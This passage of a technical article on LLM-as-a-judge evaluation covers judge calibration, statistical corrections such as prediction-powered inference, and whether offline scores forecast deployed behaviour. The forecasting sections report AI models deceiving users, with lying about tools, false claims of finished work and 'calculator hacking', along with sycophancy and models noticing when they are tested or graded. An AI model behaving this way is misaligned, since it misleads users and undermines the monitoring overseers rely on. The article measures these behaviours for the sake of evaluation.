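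Strictness makes sense for a filter like this, because wrongly rejecting a good document only means another attempt, but it makes less sense for a benchmark score. Suppose 30% of the outputs are faulty. A balanced judge accepts 20% of the faulty outputs and rejects 10% of the good ones, while a strict judge accepts only 5% of the faulty outputs but rejects 30% of the good ones. Of the outputs each judge accepts, 8.7% are faulty with the balanced judge and only 3.0% with the strict one. But the balanced judge's pass rate is 69%, close to the true rate of 70%, while the strict judge's is 50.5%.

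Even strict judges miss some faults. Tang and colleagues later masked pieces of evidence and tested whether the documents contained enough information to reconstruct them. The average score was 0.937 before they repaired the gaps.

### When the human standard moves

Annotators often work out what they want only as they read the answers, although step 1 of the loop assumes they know before they start. Someone on the support staff may pass the first ten replies that say "your refund will be processed soon". Then she reads one that gives a date, realises this is much more useful, and starts failing the vague ones. A judge can't match both her early and late labels because they follow different standards.

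This can also distort a comparison between models. If she labels all of model A's replies before model B's, she holds model B to the stricter standard. Shuffling the two models' replies together prevents that. The company should also record which version of the guidelines each label follows, and relabel the early answers when the guidelines change.

Labels can also go out of date after annotation is finished. When Qi and colleagues introduced stricter checks, the judge's measured accuracy fell from 95.6% to 82.1% on job details and from 100% to 91.4% on logical plausibility. Their review then confirmed that 67 of the human labels were outdated. With about 476 samples for each criterion, the two drops amount to at least 105 new disagreements between the judge and the labels. Even if all 67 outdated labels came from these two criteria, more than a third of those disagreements must have had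 another cause.

Reviewing only the disagreements can raise agreement but never lower it, because each label that changes moves towards the judge's verdict. It also misses errors that the judge and the annotators share. The reviewers should therefore also recheck a random sample of the cases where judge and label agreed, again without seeing the verdicts.

### Making the judge's confidence match its accuracy

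If a judge's confidence were reliable, a company could send people only the verdicts the judge was unsure of. The confidence would have to match the judge's accuracy and tend to be higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. A judge that is right 88% of the time and reports 88% confidence in every verdict meets the first requirement but not the second, so its confidence doesn't help the company choose which verdicts to review.

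A common measure of the second property is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

The probability that the judge model assigns to the word "pass" or "fail" as it writes it is the obvious measure of its confidence, but it can be unreliable, and some providers do not reveal it. Where Qi and colleagues could obtain these probabilities, at least 99.4% were above 0.999 when the judge wrote its output as JSON, so they carried almost no information. With three Qwen3.5 models, the probabilities tended to be higher on wrong verdicts than on right ones (AUROC 0.32 to 0.49).

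VERDI, their alternative, looks for inconsistencies in the explanation that the judge has already written. It uses three main signals:

- Step-verdict alignment is the share of the judge's intermediate conclusions that support its final verdict.
- Claim-level margin is the share of the checked claims that fall on the majority side.
- Evidence grounding is the share of the judge's quotations that really occur in the source, with longer quotations counting for more.

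Suppose the judge finds that the refund amount and return address in a reply about a kettle are right, but that the shop's policy doesn't cover the promised delivery date. It still passes the reply as fully accurate. Only two of its three conclusions support that verdict, so the alignment is 0.67, which is a reason to doubt the verdict.

VERDI combines these signals with simpler ones, such as the length of the explanation and the number of words like "however". A logistic regression, fitted to verdicts that people have checked, turns all the signals into a probability that the verdict is right. The table compares VERDI's AUROC with that of the token probability, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

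| Task | Token probability | VERDI |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of news summaries | 0.371 | 0.717 |
| Claims checked against Wikipedia | 0.523 | 0.737 |
| Claims checked against biomedical abstracts | 0.511 | 0.910 |
| Indeed: accuracy of job details | 0.706 | 0.915 |
| Indeed: attribution present | 0.912 | 0.806 |
| Indeed: overpromising | 0.602 | 0.459 |

VERDI works well when the judge compares claims with a source. It did worse than guessing when the judge checked for overpromising, probably because that judgment has few separate steps to examine. A company should not expect it to find doubtful verdicts about courtesy or tone.

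Qi and colleagues also measured how well the judge's confidence matched its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, over groups of verdicts with similar confidence. With GPT-5.4-mini, it ranged from 0.021 to 0.115 across six criteria and was highest on the criterion where the judge was right 99.6% of the time. They attribute this to overconfidence, but average confidence cannot exceed an accuracy of 99.6% by more than 0.4 points, so at least half of the gap must come from confidence that was too low.

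For job details, VERDI flagged 22.9% of the verdicts for review, and these included 87.7% of the errors. The judge was wrong on about 16% of all verdicts, so a reviewer would find an error in roughly six out of ten flagged verdicts, compared with one in six verdicts picked at random. These figures use the threshold that best separated errors from correct verdicts, and a threshold fixed in advance would probably do slightly worse. The regression also needs labels from the company's own work. When Qi and colleagues fitted it to one dataset and applied it to another, only the weights fitted to the Wikipedia claims transferred at all well.

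Reviewing the judge's doubtful verdicts improves them, but it does not show how many of the confident verdicts are wrong. The company also has to label a random sample of the confident verdicts to estimate the error in its overall score.

### Correcting a failure rate with sensitivity and specificity

Even a well-revised judge can give a misleading score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that if a judge agrees with people on a share r of the answers, it can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 1 − r. If the judge errs in opposite directions on two models, it can rank them wrongly unless their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r).

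For a judge with 95% agreement, that is 10 points. On SmartSearch, Qwen3-235B covers 55.1% of the gold claims and T-pro-2.1 covers 43.4%. Ignoring sampling error, this 11.7-point lead would hold even in the worst case, but judge errors could reverse T-pro-2.1's 2.5-point lead over T-Pro-2.0 with reasoning. The worst case is unlikely, but the agreement rate alone can't rule it out.

Human labels can remove this kind of error from the score. One method comes from medical screening, where it goes by the name of the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Suppose a judge looks for replies that reveal another customer's details. It flags the real cases it detects, plus some replies that are fine:

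flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 3% of replies, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, the true rate of bad replies is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78, or about 1.3%. Of 10,000 replies, about 128 are bad. The judge flags 103 of these and 197 of the 9,872 good replies. About two in three flags are therefore false, although the judge is wrong about only 2% of the good replies.

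The corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. It would be zero at a specificity of 0.97 and 2.5% at 0.99. A company that has labelled 400 good replies knows the specificity only to within about 1.4 points, which isn't enough to distinguish between these cases. For a failure this rare, correcting the judge's rate is less accurate than doing without the judge. Labelling 400 random replies would give the true rate to within about 1.1 points, while using the same 400 labels for the correction would give it to within about 1.8 points.

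Pinterest faces the same problem in its daily measurement of rule-breaking posts. Dobi and colleagues describe this correction as optional, and in production they prefer to keep the main figure simple and monitor the labelling model's error rates over time. This is reasonable for following a trend, because a constant error rate does not change the direction of a rise or fall, but the uncorrected figure does not give the true level.

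#### Why the correction widens the interval

The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. An imperfect judge also shrinks the differences between models, and J is the fraction of the difference that remains. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, so J is 0.6. A model with a true pass rate of 50% scores 60% and one with a true pass rate of 90% scores 84%, so the real gap of 40 points shrinks to 24.

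Dividing by J restores the gap, but it enlarges the random error as well. Let f be the flagged rate over N judged items and θ the corrected rate. Let s be the sensitivity, measured on m₁ labelled failures, and c the specificity, measured on m₀ labelled good answers. The standard error is approximately

SE = √( f(1 − f)/N + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ ) / J

When there are many judged items, the first term is close to zero, and the size of the labelled set determines the precision. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for samples in which the judge makes few or no errors.

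In simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 labels, 95% intervals based on the raw score almost never contained the true value, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, the corrected intervals covered the true win rates of six models 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Lee and colleagues also work out when the correction beats using the same labels for a plain human evaluation. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, it must be right more than 85.4% of the time, even when the true pass rate is 50%, the most favorable case. A judge that is right 90% of the time helps only when the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons.

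### Prediction-powered inference

Another correction skips the error rates and estimates the judge's bias directly. It takes the judge's average over all the items and adds the average difference between human and judge on the labelled ones:

estimate = judge's mean on all items + mean of (human − judge) on labelled items

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It works because the labelled items are a random sample of the same answers, so the judge's bias on them is, on average, the same as on the rest.

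Suppose the judge passes 82% of 10,000 answers. People label another 400 answers from the same model. The judge passes 83% of these and the people pass 78%. The judge's pass rate is 5 points too high on the labelled answers, so the corrected estimate of the model's pass rate is 0.82 + (0.78 − 0.83) = 0.77.

The standard error has one part for each sample:

SE = √( variance of judge / N + variance of (human − judge) / n )

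The judge's verdicts have a variance of 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.148. Human and judge disagree on 48 of the 400 labelled answers (12%). The judge passes 34 that the people fail and fails 14 that they pass. The human verdict minus the judge's is therefore −1 on 34 answers, +1 on 14 and 0 on the rest, with a variance of 0.12 − 0.05² = 0.1175. Combining the 10,000 judge verdicts with the 400 labels gives a standard error of √(0.148/10,000 + 0.1175/400) = 0.018, compared with √(0.78 × 0.22/400) = 0.021 from the labels alone.

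The estimate becomes more precise if it uses the human pass rate for each judge verdict. In the labelled sample, people passed 89.8% of the answers the judge passed and 20.6% of those it failed. The judge passed 82% of the large set and failed 18%, so the estimated pass rate is 0.82 × 0.898 + 0.18 × 0.206 = 0.773. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, this approach is equivalent in large samples to a tuned version of prediction-powered inference called PPI++. PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor λ, chosen to minimise the variance of the estimate. If the judge is useless, λ is 0 and the estimate uses only the human labels.

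For scores on a scale, the same idea applies to each grade. If people give an average of 3.4 to the answers the judge scores as 4, each 4 in the large set counts as 3.4.

Here are all the methods on the same example.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.820 | 0.004 |
| Human labels alone | 0.780 | 0.021 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.762 | 0.028 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.770 | 0.018 |
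| Tuned version (PPI++) | 0.773 | 0.016 |

Using the judge alone gives by far the smallest standard error, but it estimates the judge's pass rate rather than the true pass rate. Its 95% interval, about 0.81 to 0.83, excludes every corrected estimate. The sensitivity and specificity correction is less precise than using the labels alone, because the judge fails only 61% of the bad answers and J is only 0.57. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than this correction when both use the same random labels.

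### How many labels can a judge save?

In the example, prediction-powered inference makes an estimate from 400 labels about as precise as one from 556 labels alone, and the tuned version raises the equivalent to about 643. These are modest gains for 10,000 extra verdicts.

More verdicts would hardly help, because about 95% of the remaining variance comes from the 400 labelled answers. Judging a million answers instead of 10,000 would only reduce the standard error from 0.0176 to 0.0171. The verdicts already give a precise estimate of the judge's overall rating of the model, but only human labels can measure how far that rating is from people's. Improving the judge would help more. If it disagreed with people on only 5% of answers, always by being too generous, the standard error would fall to about 0.012.

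Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method using n random human labels and any number of pass-or-fail verdicts from the judge can make those labels worth more than n / (1 − ρ²) random labels, where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts. In the example, ρ² is 0.39, so no such method can exceed a factor of 1.65. The tuned version reaches 1.61.

They then show that ρ² is at most 0.5, and the factor therefore at most 2, when the judge agrees with people on at least half of the answers but no more often than the model is right. This condition applies when evaluating a new model that is better than its judge. It does not hold in the example, where the judge agrees with people on 88% of answers and the model passes about 77%, but it would hold for a model that passed 92%.

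Judges with the same agreement rate can therefore save very different numbers of human labels. If half of a model's answers are good, and the judge is right on 90% of both the good and the bad ones, each human label counts for as much as 2.8 would without the judge. A judge that passes everything also has 90% agreement when 90% of the answers are good, but it saves no labels.

In experiments with exam questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found factors below 2 in nearly every case. The exceptions came from strong models judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its pass-or-fail verdicts helped a little. The experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on the models, and it still applies to a stronger judge if the models it evaluates have improved just as much.

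A judge may exceed the limit and save more than half of the labels when judging is much easier than doing the task. For example, comparing a complaint category with a gold answer is easier than choosing the category. Gold answers help less when the judge evaluates open-ended replies.

### When the corrections fail

Both corrections assume that the judge makes the same errors on the labelled answers as on the rest. This assumption is safest when the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers the company wants to score. Labelling a new sample for every model is expensive, so a company may be tempted to reuse the sample from an earlier model.

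Prediction-powered inference does not allow this. Suppose the company keeps the 400 labels from the example and tests a new model with a true pass rate of 90%. If the judge's error rates on good and bad answers stay the same, it will pass 89.8% of the new model's answers, which is close to the true rate. Subtracting the old bias of 5 points gives 84.8%. The judge overstated the old model's pass rate because that model produced more bad answers that the judge could wrongly pass.

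The sensitivity and specificity correction would give the right answer here, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it despite its larger variance. It remains valid when the pass rate changes, as long as the judge's error rates on good and on bad answers stay the same.

A judge's error rates may differ from one model to another. Suppose the judge passes 95% of good answers from either model, but passes 20% of model A's bad answers and 50% of model B's, because B's mistakes are harder to spot. If the true pass rates are 80% for A and 75% for B, the judge will report 80% for A and 83.75% for B. Correcting both results with error rates measured on A gives 80% and 85%, which widens B's false lead from 3.75 to 5 percentage points.

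*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this with real models. Mistral Large judged the answers Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to exam questions with known answers. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
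| Sensitivity and specificity, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Sensitivity and specificity, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction with shared labels put Gemma 33 points behind when it was actually ahead, with an interval far from zero. Using separate labels for each model removed this confident error but made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the right winner, but its interval did not contain the true lead.

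In biology, measuring J for each model would have revealed the difference. The maths result is more worrying. The two values of J were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for their difference included zero, so sharing the labels looked acceptable. The shared correction still gave Qwen a significant lead when the models were practically equal. Two subjects and two models are too few to show how often this happens, but they do show that an interval including zero is not enough to justify sharing labels when the models are close.

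Checking whether the judge's error rates match across models also requires labels on each model's answers, so sharing one estimate of them saves less labeling than it first seems to. For an important decision, it is safer to have people label a random sample of each finalist's answers and use PPI++. Both models' answers should come from the same requests, and the analysis should keep each pair together, because a request that is hard for one model is often hard for the other.

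A judge that is worse at a task than the models it evaluates can rank them in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues prove this for a judge that answers each question itself and marks a model right if their answers match. For example, a judge might get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, while model A gets the same 80 plus 10 more and model B gets the same 80 plus 15 more. Model A scores 90 because it agrees with the judge on the 80 questions both get right and the 10 both get wrong. Model B is more accurate but scores only 85, because it shares just 5 of the judge's mistakes.

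The judge's error rates can also differ between strata. Suppose the judge overstates the pass rate by 2 points on support tickets and by 12 points on contract clauses, and the test set contains equal numbers of both. The overall bias is 7 points. If all the human labels come from tickets, the correction subtracts only 2 points and leaves a bias of 5. The company can avoid this by estimating the bias in each stratum and weighting the results as it weights the scores. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, and has a stratified version for judges whose accuracy varies across the test set. Both methods are limited by the number of labels, since 400 labels divided among eight strata leave only 50 for each.

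Fiedler recommends that a report state whether its scores are raw or corrected, which method it used, how many labels it had and whether the models shared them. It should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and state which kinds of random variation the score intervals include. If the error rates are poor or differ between models, he advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the method that gives the most favourable result.

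### When the judge changes

A judge's measured error rates apply only to the model, prompt and decoding parameters used when they were measured. The three changes that raised SmartSearch's agreement to 95% would also have invalidated any earlier estimate of its bias. Such changes can have a large effect, as the switch from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-V3.1 showed on the in-house Arena.

Changing the judge does not require new human labels, because the labels describe the answers. Fiedler points out that the company can run the new judge on the answers people have already labelled. In the example with 400 labels, suppose a new judge passes 75% of the 10,000 answers and 76% of the labelled ones. The raw score drops from 82% to 75%, which would look like a serious decline in the model, but the corrected estimate is 0.75 + (0.78 − 0.76) = 0.77, the same as before.

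This works only if the company has stored the labelled answers along with everything the judge needs to read.

At Pinterest, the labelling model and its prompt must reach a minimum quality on posts labelled by policy experts before a new measurement starts. After that, people check a random part of each day's sample, and the team periodically tests the model on a refreshed set of expert labels. Dobi and colleagues say these tests should reveal changes in the policy, the posts and the model. The system also stores the versions of the model, prompt and policy with each day's results, so the team can trace a sudden jump to its cause.

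An outside provider that hosts the judge may not supply a version number, and may update the model without changing its name. The company can detect such changes by running the judge on the same few hundred stored answers before each evaluation. Any shift in the verdicts beyond the judge's usual variation between runs must come from the judge or its settings.

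## Do the scores predict behaviour in deployment, and for how long?

A judge that agrees with annotators gives stored answers roughly the scores people would have given them. This doesn't show how well the new model will handle next month's requests, or whether users will be better off when the score rises. Suppose the shop's new model writes more courteous replies about broken kettles, which both the judge and the support staff prefer, but the replies are vaguer about when the refund will arrive. More customers may then write in again.

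Schultzberg (2026), of Spotify, analyses this gap in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* Agreement with people is measured on single answers, but a company deploys a change, such as a new model or prompt, so it needs evidence that past changes which raised the score also improved the outcome it cares about. The unequal judge errors described earlier make this harder. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a judge marks as good 90% of the old system's good answers but only 87% of the new one's, and a real gain of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points.

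### Making a forecast that can fail

A company can test its benchmark as a predictor by writing down a forecast and comparing it with later traffic:

1. Before the release, the engineer records the failure rate she expects for each kind of request, the scoring procedure and the dates on which she will measure.
2. She also records a baseline forecast. The simplest is that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one.
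3. After the release, she draws a random sample of live requests from those dates and scores the answers in the same way.
4. She checks whether her forecast came closer than the baseline.

Successive models often behave alike, so a benchmark's forecast can be accurate but no more useful than assuming the new model will fail as often as the old one. Suppose the old model fails on 12% of requests and the benchmark predicts 9% for the new one. If the prediction is right, the engineer needs to score about 850 live answers for an 80% chance of ruling out a 12% failure rate.

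### OpenAI's forecasts for the GPT-5 series

Williams and colleagues carried out the largest published test of this kind, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 releases. They took conversations from each model's deployment, had its successor write new replies, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies. Eleven are types of harmful content, such as harassment. Most of the others are forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

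The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the replay software, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and did not look at the live results until 21 April. They therefore made the revised forecasts without seeing the outcomes, although the model was already in use. The live sample contained about 700,000 conversations from the second and third weeks after release.

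The same GPT-5 grader labelled the replayed and the live replies, so the study tests whether replay predicts the labels the grader will give live replies. Mistakes the grader makes in both places don't count against the forecast. The misbehaviour studied is also fairly rare, with the most common kind occurring in about 0.3% of GPT-5.4's live replies, so the results provide little evidence about forecasting the ordinary quality scores that T-Tech reports.

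#### The hard set it was compared with

OpenAI already had a test set drawn from traffic, which it calls Production Benchmarks or Challenging Prompts in its system cards (the safety reports that accompany its models). According to the GPT-5 card, it built this set because its models had come to score almost perfectly on an older one. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says that the prompts come from cases that existing models did not yet handle well, and that error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

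Williams and colleagues made forecasts from this hard set by assuming that if a new model failed on it more often than the old one, the live rate would rise too. The hard set covers nine of the harmful-content categories, which gives 27 comparisons across the three model changes. The table shows how often each method predicted the right direction.

| Actual change in the live rate | Comparisons | Replay right | Hard set right |
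|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5-fold | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

For the larger changes, replay was right and the hard set wrong in five comparisons, and the reverse never happened. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, a five-to-nil split in either direction would occur one time in 16. Three of the five comparisons concern extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the hard set, so the hard set predicted no change. The live rates changed 2.5-fold to 18-fold, but from very low levels. A rate of 2 per 100,000 is only about four cases in 200,000 replies.

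For the smaller changes, neither method predicted the direction much better than chance. A company also can't know before a release which rates will change by 1.5-fold, only how large the predicted changes are. By the study's rounded figures, replay predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 comparisons and got the direction right in 10 of those 12.

Hard sets also concentrate borderline cases, where grading is most likely to go wrong. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the share of acceptable answers in the hate category falls from 94.3% to 86.8%. OpenAI found that the model had been translating offensive text at users' request, which the company's policies allow.

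### Where the forecasts failed

Forecasting the rate itself is harder than forecasting its direction. Williams and colleagues compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with a baseline that assumed each rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level. Their scoring rule gives a forecast a larger penalty when it assigned a lower probability to the observed number of cases. Replay scored better than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). The table shows two of its successes and the two failures that hurt its score most, in cases per 100,000 replies.

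| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay did impressively well in the first row, predicting almost exactly a threefold rise that the baseline would have missed. The last row, calculator hacking, is the worst result in the study. In this behaviour, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low. Anyone who compared it with GPT-5.2's live rate would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but it tripled.

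Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, over all three forecast releases. The correlation is high mostly because some behaviours are always far more common than others, so it makes the forecasts look much better than the baseline comparison does. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. Replay came within a factor of two of the live rate in 15 of the 20 categories, and GPT-5.2's rates did so in 13.

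Replay was most useful when rates had changed substantially. Its error was smaller than that of the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates moved by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. When little has changed, the old live rate is hard to improve on because the replay setup adds errors of its own.

The hard set can also be used to estimate the live failure rate if somebody works out how the two rates are related. Williams and colleagues did this by fitting a separate line for each category to the results of three earlier models. Replay was closer to the live rate than these estimates in 6 of 9 categories, and better on average (p = 0.047). They do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. Before the corrections, replay was closer in 8 of 9 categories (p = 0.006).

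Both mistakes had favoured replay. One was in the code for the hard set's estimates. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the baseline look much worse than it was. With both mistakes, the comparison with the old rates had p = 0.20. A company that tests its own benchmark should check the baseline's numbers as carefully as the forecast's, because a baseline error that makes the new method look good is easy to overlook.

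Besides estimating rates, the team used replay to look for new kinds of misbehaviour. An automated search of the replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but this is a single retrospective success with a fairly common behaviour. Replay will probably miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million.

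#### Errors of environment and errors of traffic

A replay forecast can be wrong because the test setup differs from the live service, or because the old conversations differ from the new ones. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own logged conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. Any difference between the two replay results must come from the conversations, and any difference between GPT-5.4's result on its own conversations and its live rate must come from the test setup.

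Suppose a model misbehaves 30 times per 100,000 live replies, 10 times when replayed on its own traffic and 8 times when replayed on its predecessor's. The forecast of 8 is 3.75 times too low, because the replay environment lowers it by a factor of 3 and the older traffic lowers it by another factor of 1.25. The two errors can also partly cancel. If the replay on the older traffic had given 20, the traffic error would have doubled the forecast, leaving it only 1.5 times too low.

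With a perfect environment, the study's largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The team suspects its replay software generated answers differently from the live service, and says it has since fixed this. In the GPT-5.5 card, published two months before the study, OpenAI still warns of "significant biases" when GPT-5.4 is replayed on its own traffic.

Another company can run the same check before it releases anything. If the current model's rate in replay is half its live rate, doubling the candidate's forecast is a reasonable first correction. This correction will fail if the candidate reacts differently to the unrealistic parts of the setup than the current model does, so the company should make the setup more realistic where it can.

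OpenAI now uses replay in its safety reviews before release to supplement targeted tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). That role is sensible because replay predicts large changes fairly well but can miss one badly.

### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside researchers and companies with new products have no logs to replay. Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could substitute by replaying the last turn of 100,000 of its conversations with each of three models. The forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those from recent ChatGPT traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

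In a companion article, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extend the test to five models. Within each category, the models' ranking by WildChat rate had an average correlation of 0.57 with their ranking by live rate. They call the predictions surprisingly accurate, given that the WildChat conversations are two to three years older than the live traffic. But the spread is wide, with 95% of the predictions within a factor of about 11 of the live rates.

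The errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools, such as calculator hacking and false claims of finished work. WildChat contains little that resembles agent or tool use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have one or two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

Outside researchers usually can't see a model's reasoning. When the grader wasn't given the reasoning, the average error on deceptive and similar behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error roughly tripled in one category, concealed uncertainty.

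WildChat can help a company narrow down candidate chat models before launch. Once the company has its own traffic, WildChat is a poor substitute for it, especially if much of that traffic contains templates and JSON fields, as T-Tech's does.

### Do models behave differently because they recognise a test?

A forecast will also fail if a model behaves better when it suspects that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, but nearly all conventional evaluations. Williams and colleagues also searched the model's reasoning for signs that it was considering how its answer would be graded or monitored. They found these signs in 0.12% of live conversations and 0.076% of replayed ones, compared with 29% of tasks in the public coding benchmark SWE-Bench and 62% to 76% of tests for scheming and cheating.

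The model recognised the conventional tests mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions. An internal benchmark built from logged requests avoids most of these clues, provided nobody tidies up the prompts. Questions written by annotators, like those in SmartSearch, may be easier to recognise.

### T-Tech's rollout

T-Tech has much weaker evidence that its benchmarks predict behaviour in deployment. Tsymboi and colleagues say they matched the in-house function-calling benchmark to traffic "so that aggregate scores predict real deployed performance", but they report no comparison between scores and later performance. They do report that T-pro-2.1 handled half of the platform's traffic six months after its introduction, and that few teams went back to another model.

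The small number of rollbacks rules out a severe failure, because many of the 200 applications would presumably have dropped the model if it had failed at common tasks. But the company wanted to move its traffic to one model, and the new one cost much less to run, so teams had reasons to accept it even if it was slightly worse. A team may also not notice a small loss of quality. The report doesn't give the number of rollbacks or the number of teams that tried the model, so the rollback rate is unknown.

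The rollbacks came from teams that needed more capable agents than a model of this size can provide. This partly fits the benchmark results. T-pro-2.1 scored 0.557 on SmartSearch, the only multi-step in-house test, while the much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.669.

T-Tech could use the same rollout to test the benchmark properly. Before moving each application, it could record the benchmark's prediction of how well the new model will handle that application's requests, then see which teams return to their old model. If 10 of 200 applications returned, and 8 of these were among the 50 with the worst predictions, the benchmark would have shown predictive value, since chance would put only two or three in that group on average.

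### Do users benefit when the score rises?

The comparisons so far have been between scores on stored requests and the same kind of scores on live ones. Companies usually care about later outcomes, such as whether customers find what they want or come back. Few published studies compare offline scores with these outcomes, and their results conflict.

*A/B Agent* (2026) gives the most favourable result. An LLM scored business strategies offline, and its scores correlated at 0.67 with the results of online A/B tests. The scores also separated helpful strategies from harmful ones with an AUROC of 0.87. The system that wrote each strategy could see only experiments from before the one it was planning for, which guards against leakage of the test results. However, scoring a plan is a different task from scoring a model's replies to users.

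The GPT-5 system card reports a result from a test closer to a company's internal benchmark. OpenAI scored models for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, on prompts resembling real traffic. The score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI had used such scores as a reward in training, so the improvement could have been limited to the test prompts, but it also appeared in live traffic. The A/B tests measured how common sycophantic replies were, not how they affected users. A single comparison also can't show how reliably offline improvements lead to online ones.

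Schultzberg compared changes in an LLM's ratings with changes in clicks across 183 experiments and found almost no relationship. The experiments came from the archive of Upworthy, a website that tested alternative headlines on its readers. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. After he corrected for random error, the change in the rating explained about 2% of the variation in the change in clicks. On this evidence, a rule that limited the risk of harm to 10% would require the rating to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so it would approve no changes.

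The judge measured clarity, but readers may click on a headline because it is unclear, so the weak result isn't surprising. A judge built to predict clicks might still work. The result does show that precise measurement doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. A company that scores courtesy when it wants fewer repeat complaints may be making the same mistake.

Judges also do badly when researchers ask them to predict users' reactions directly. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested four judges on personalised research reports that real users had liked or disliked. The judges saw the same papers and highlights as the users, plus six examples, and still predicted satisfaction no better than always giving the more common answer. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes six weeks of registered attempts to predict which of two web pages had won an A/B test. Most failed,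 and the one remaining approach gave an inconclusive result on new tests.

According to the same paper, other claims in this field can look so good because published collections of A/B tests mostly contain wins for the changed page. A judge that always picks the changed page is therefore right 75% to 85% of the time. A company's own archive may have the same bias if nobody records the changes that failed.

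#### Why a better answer may not help

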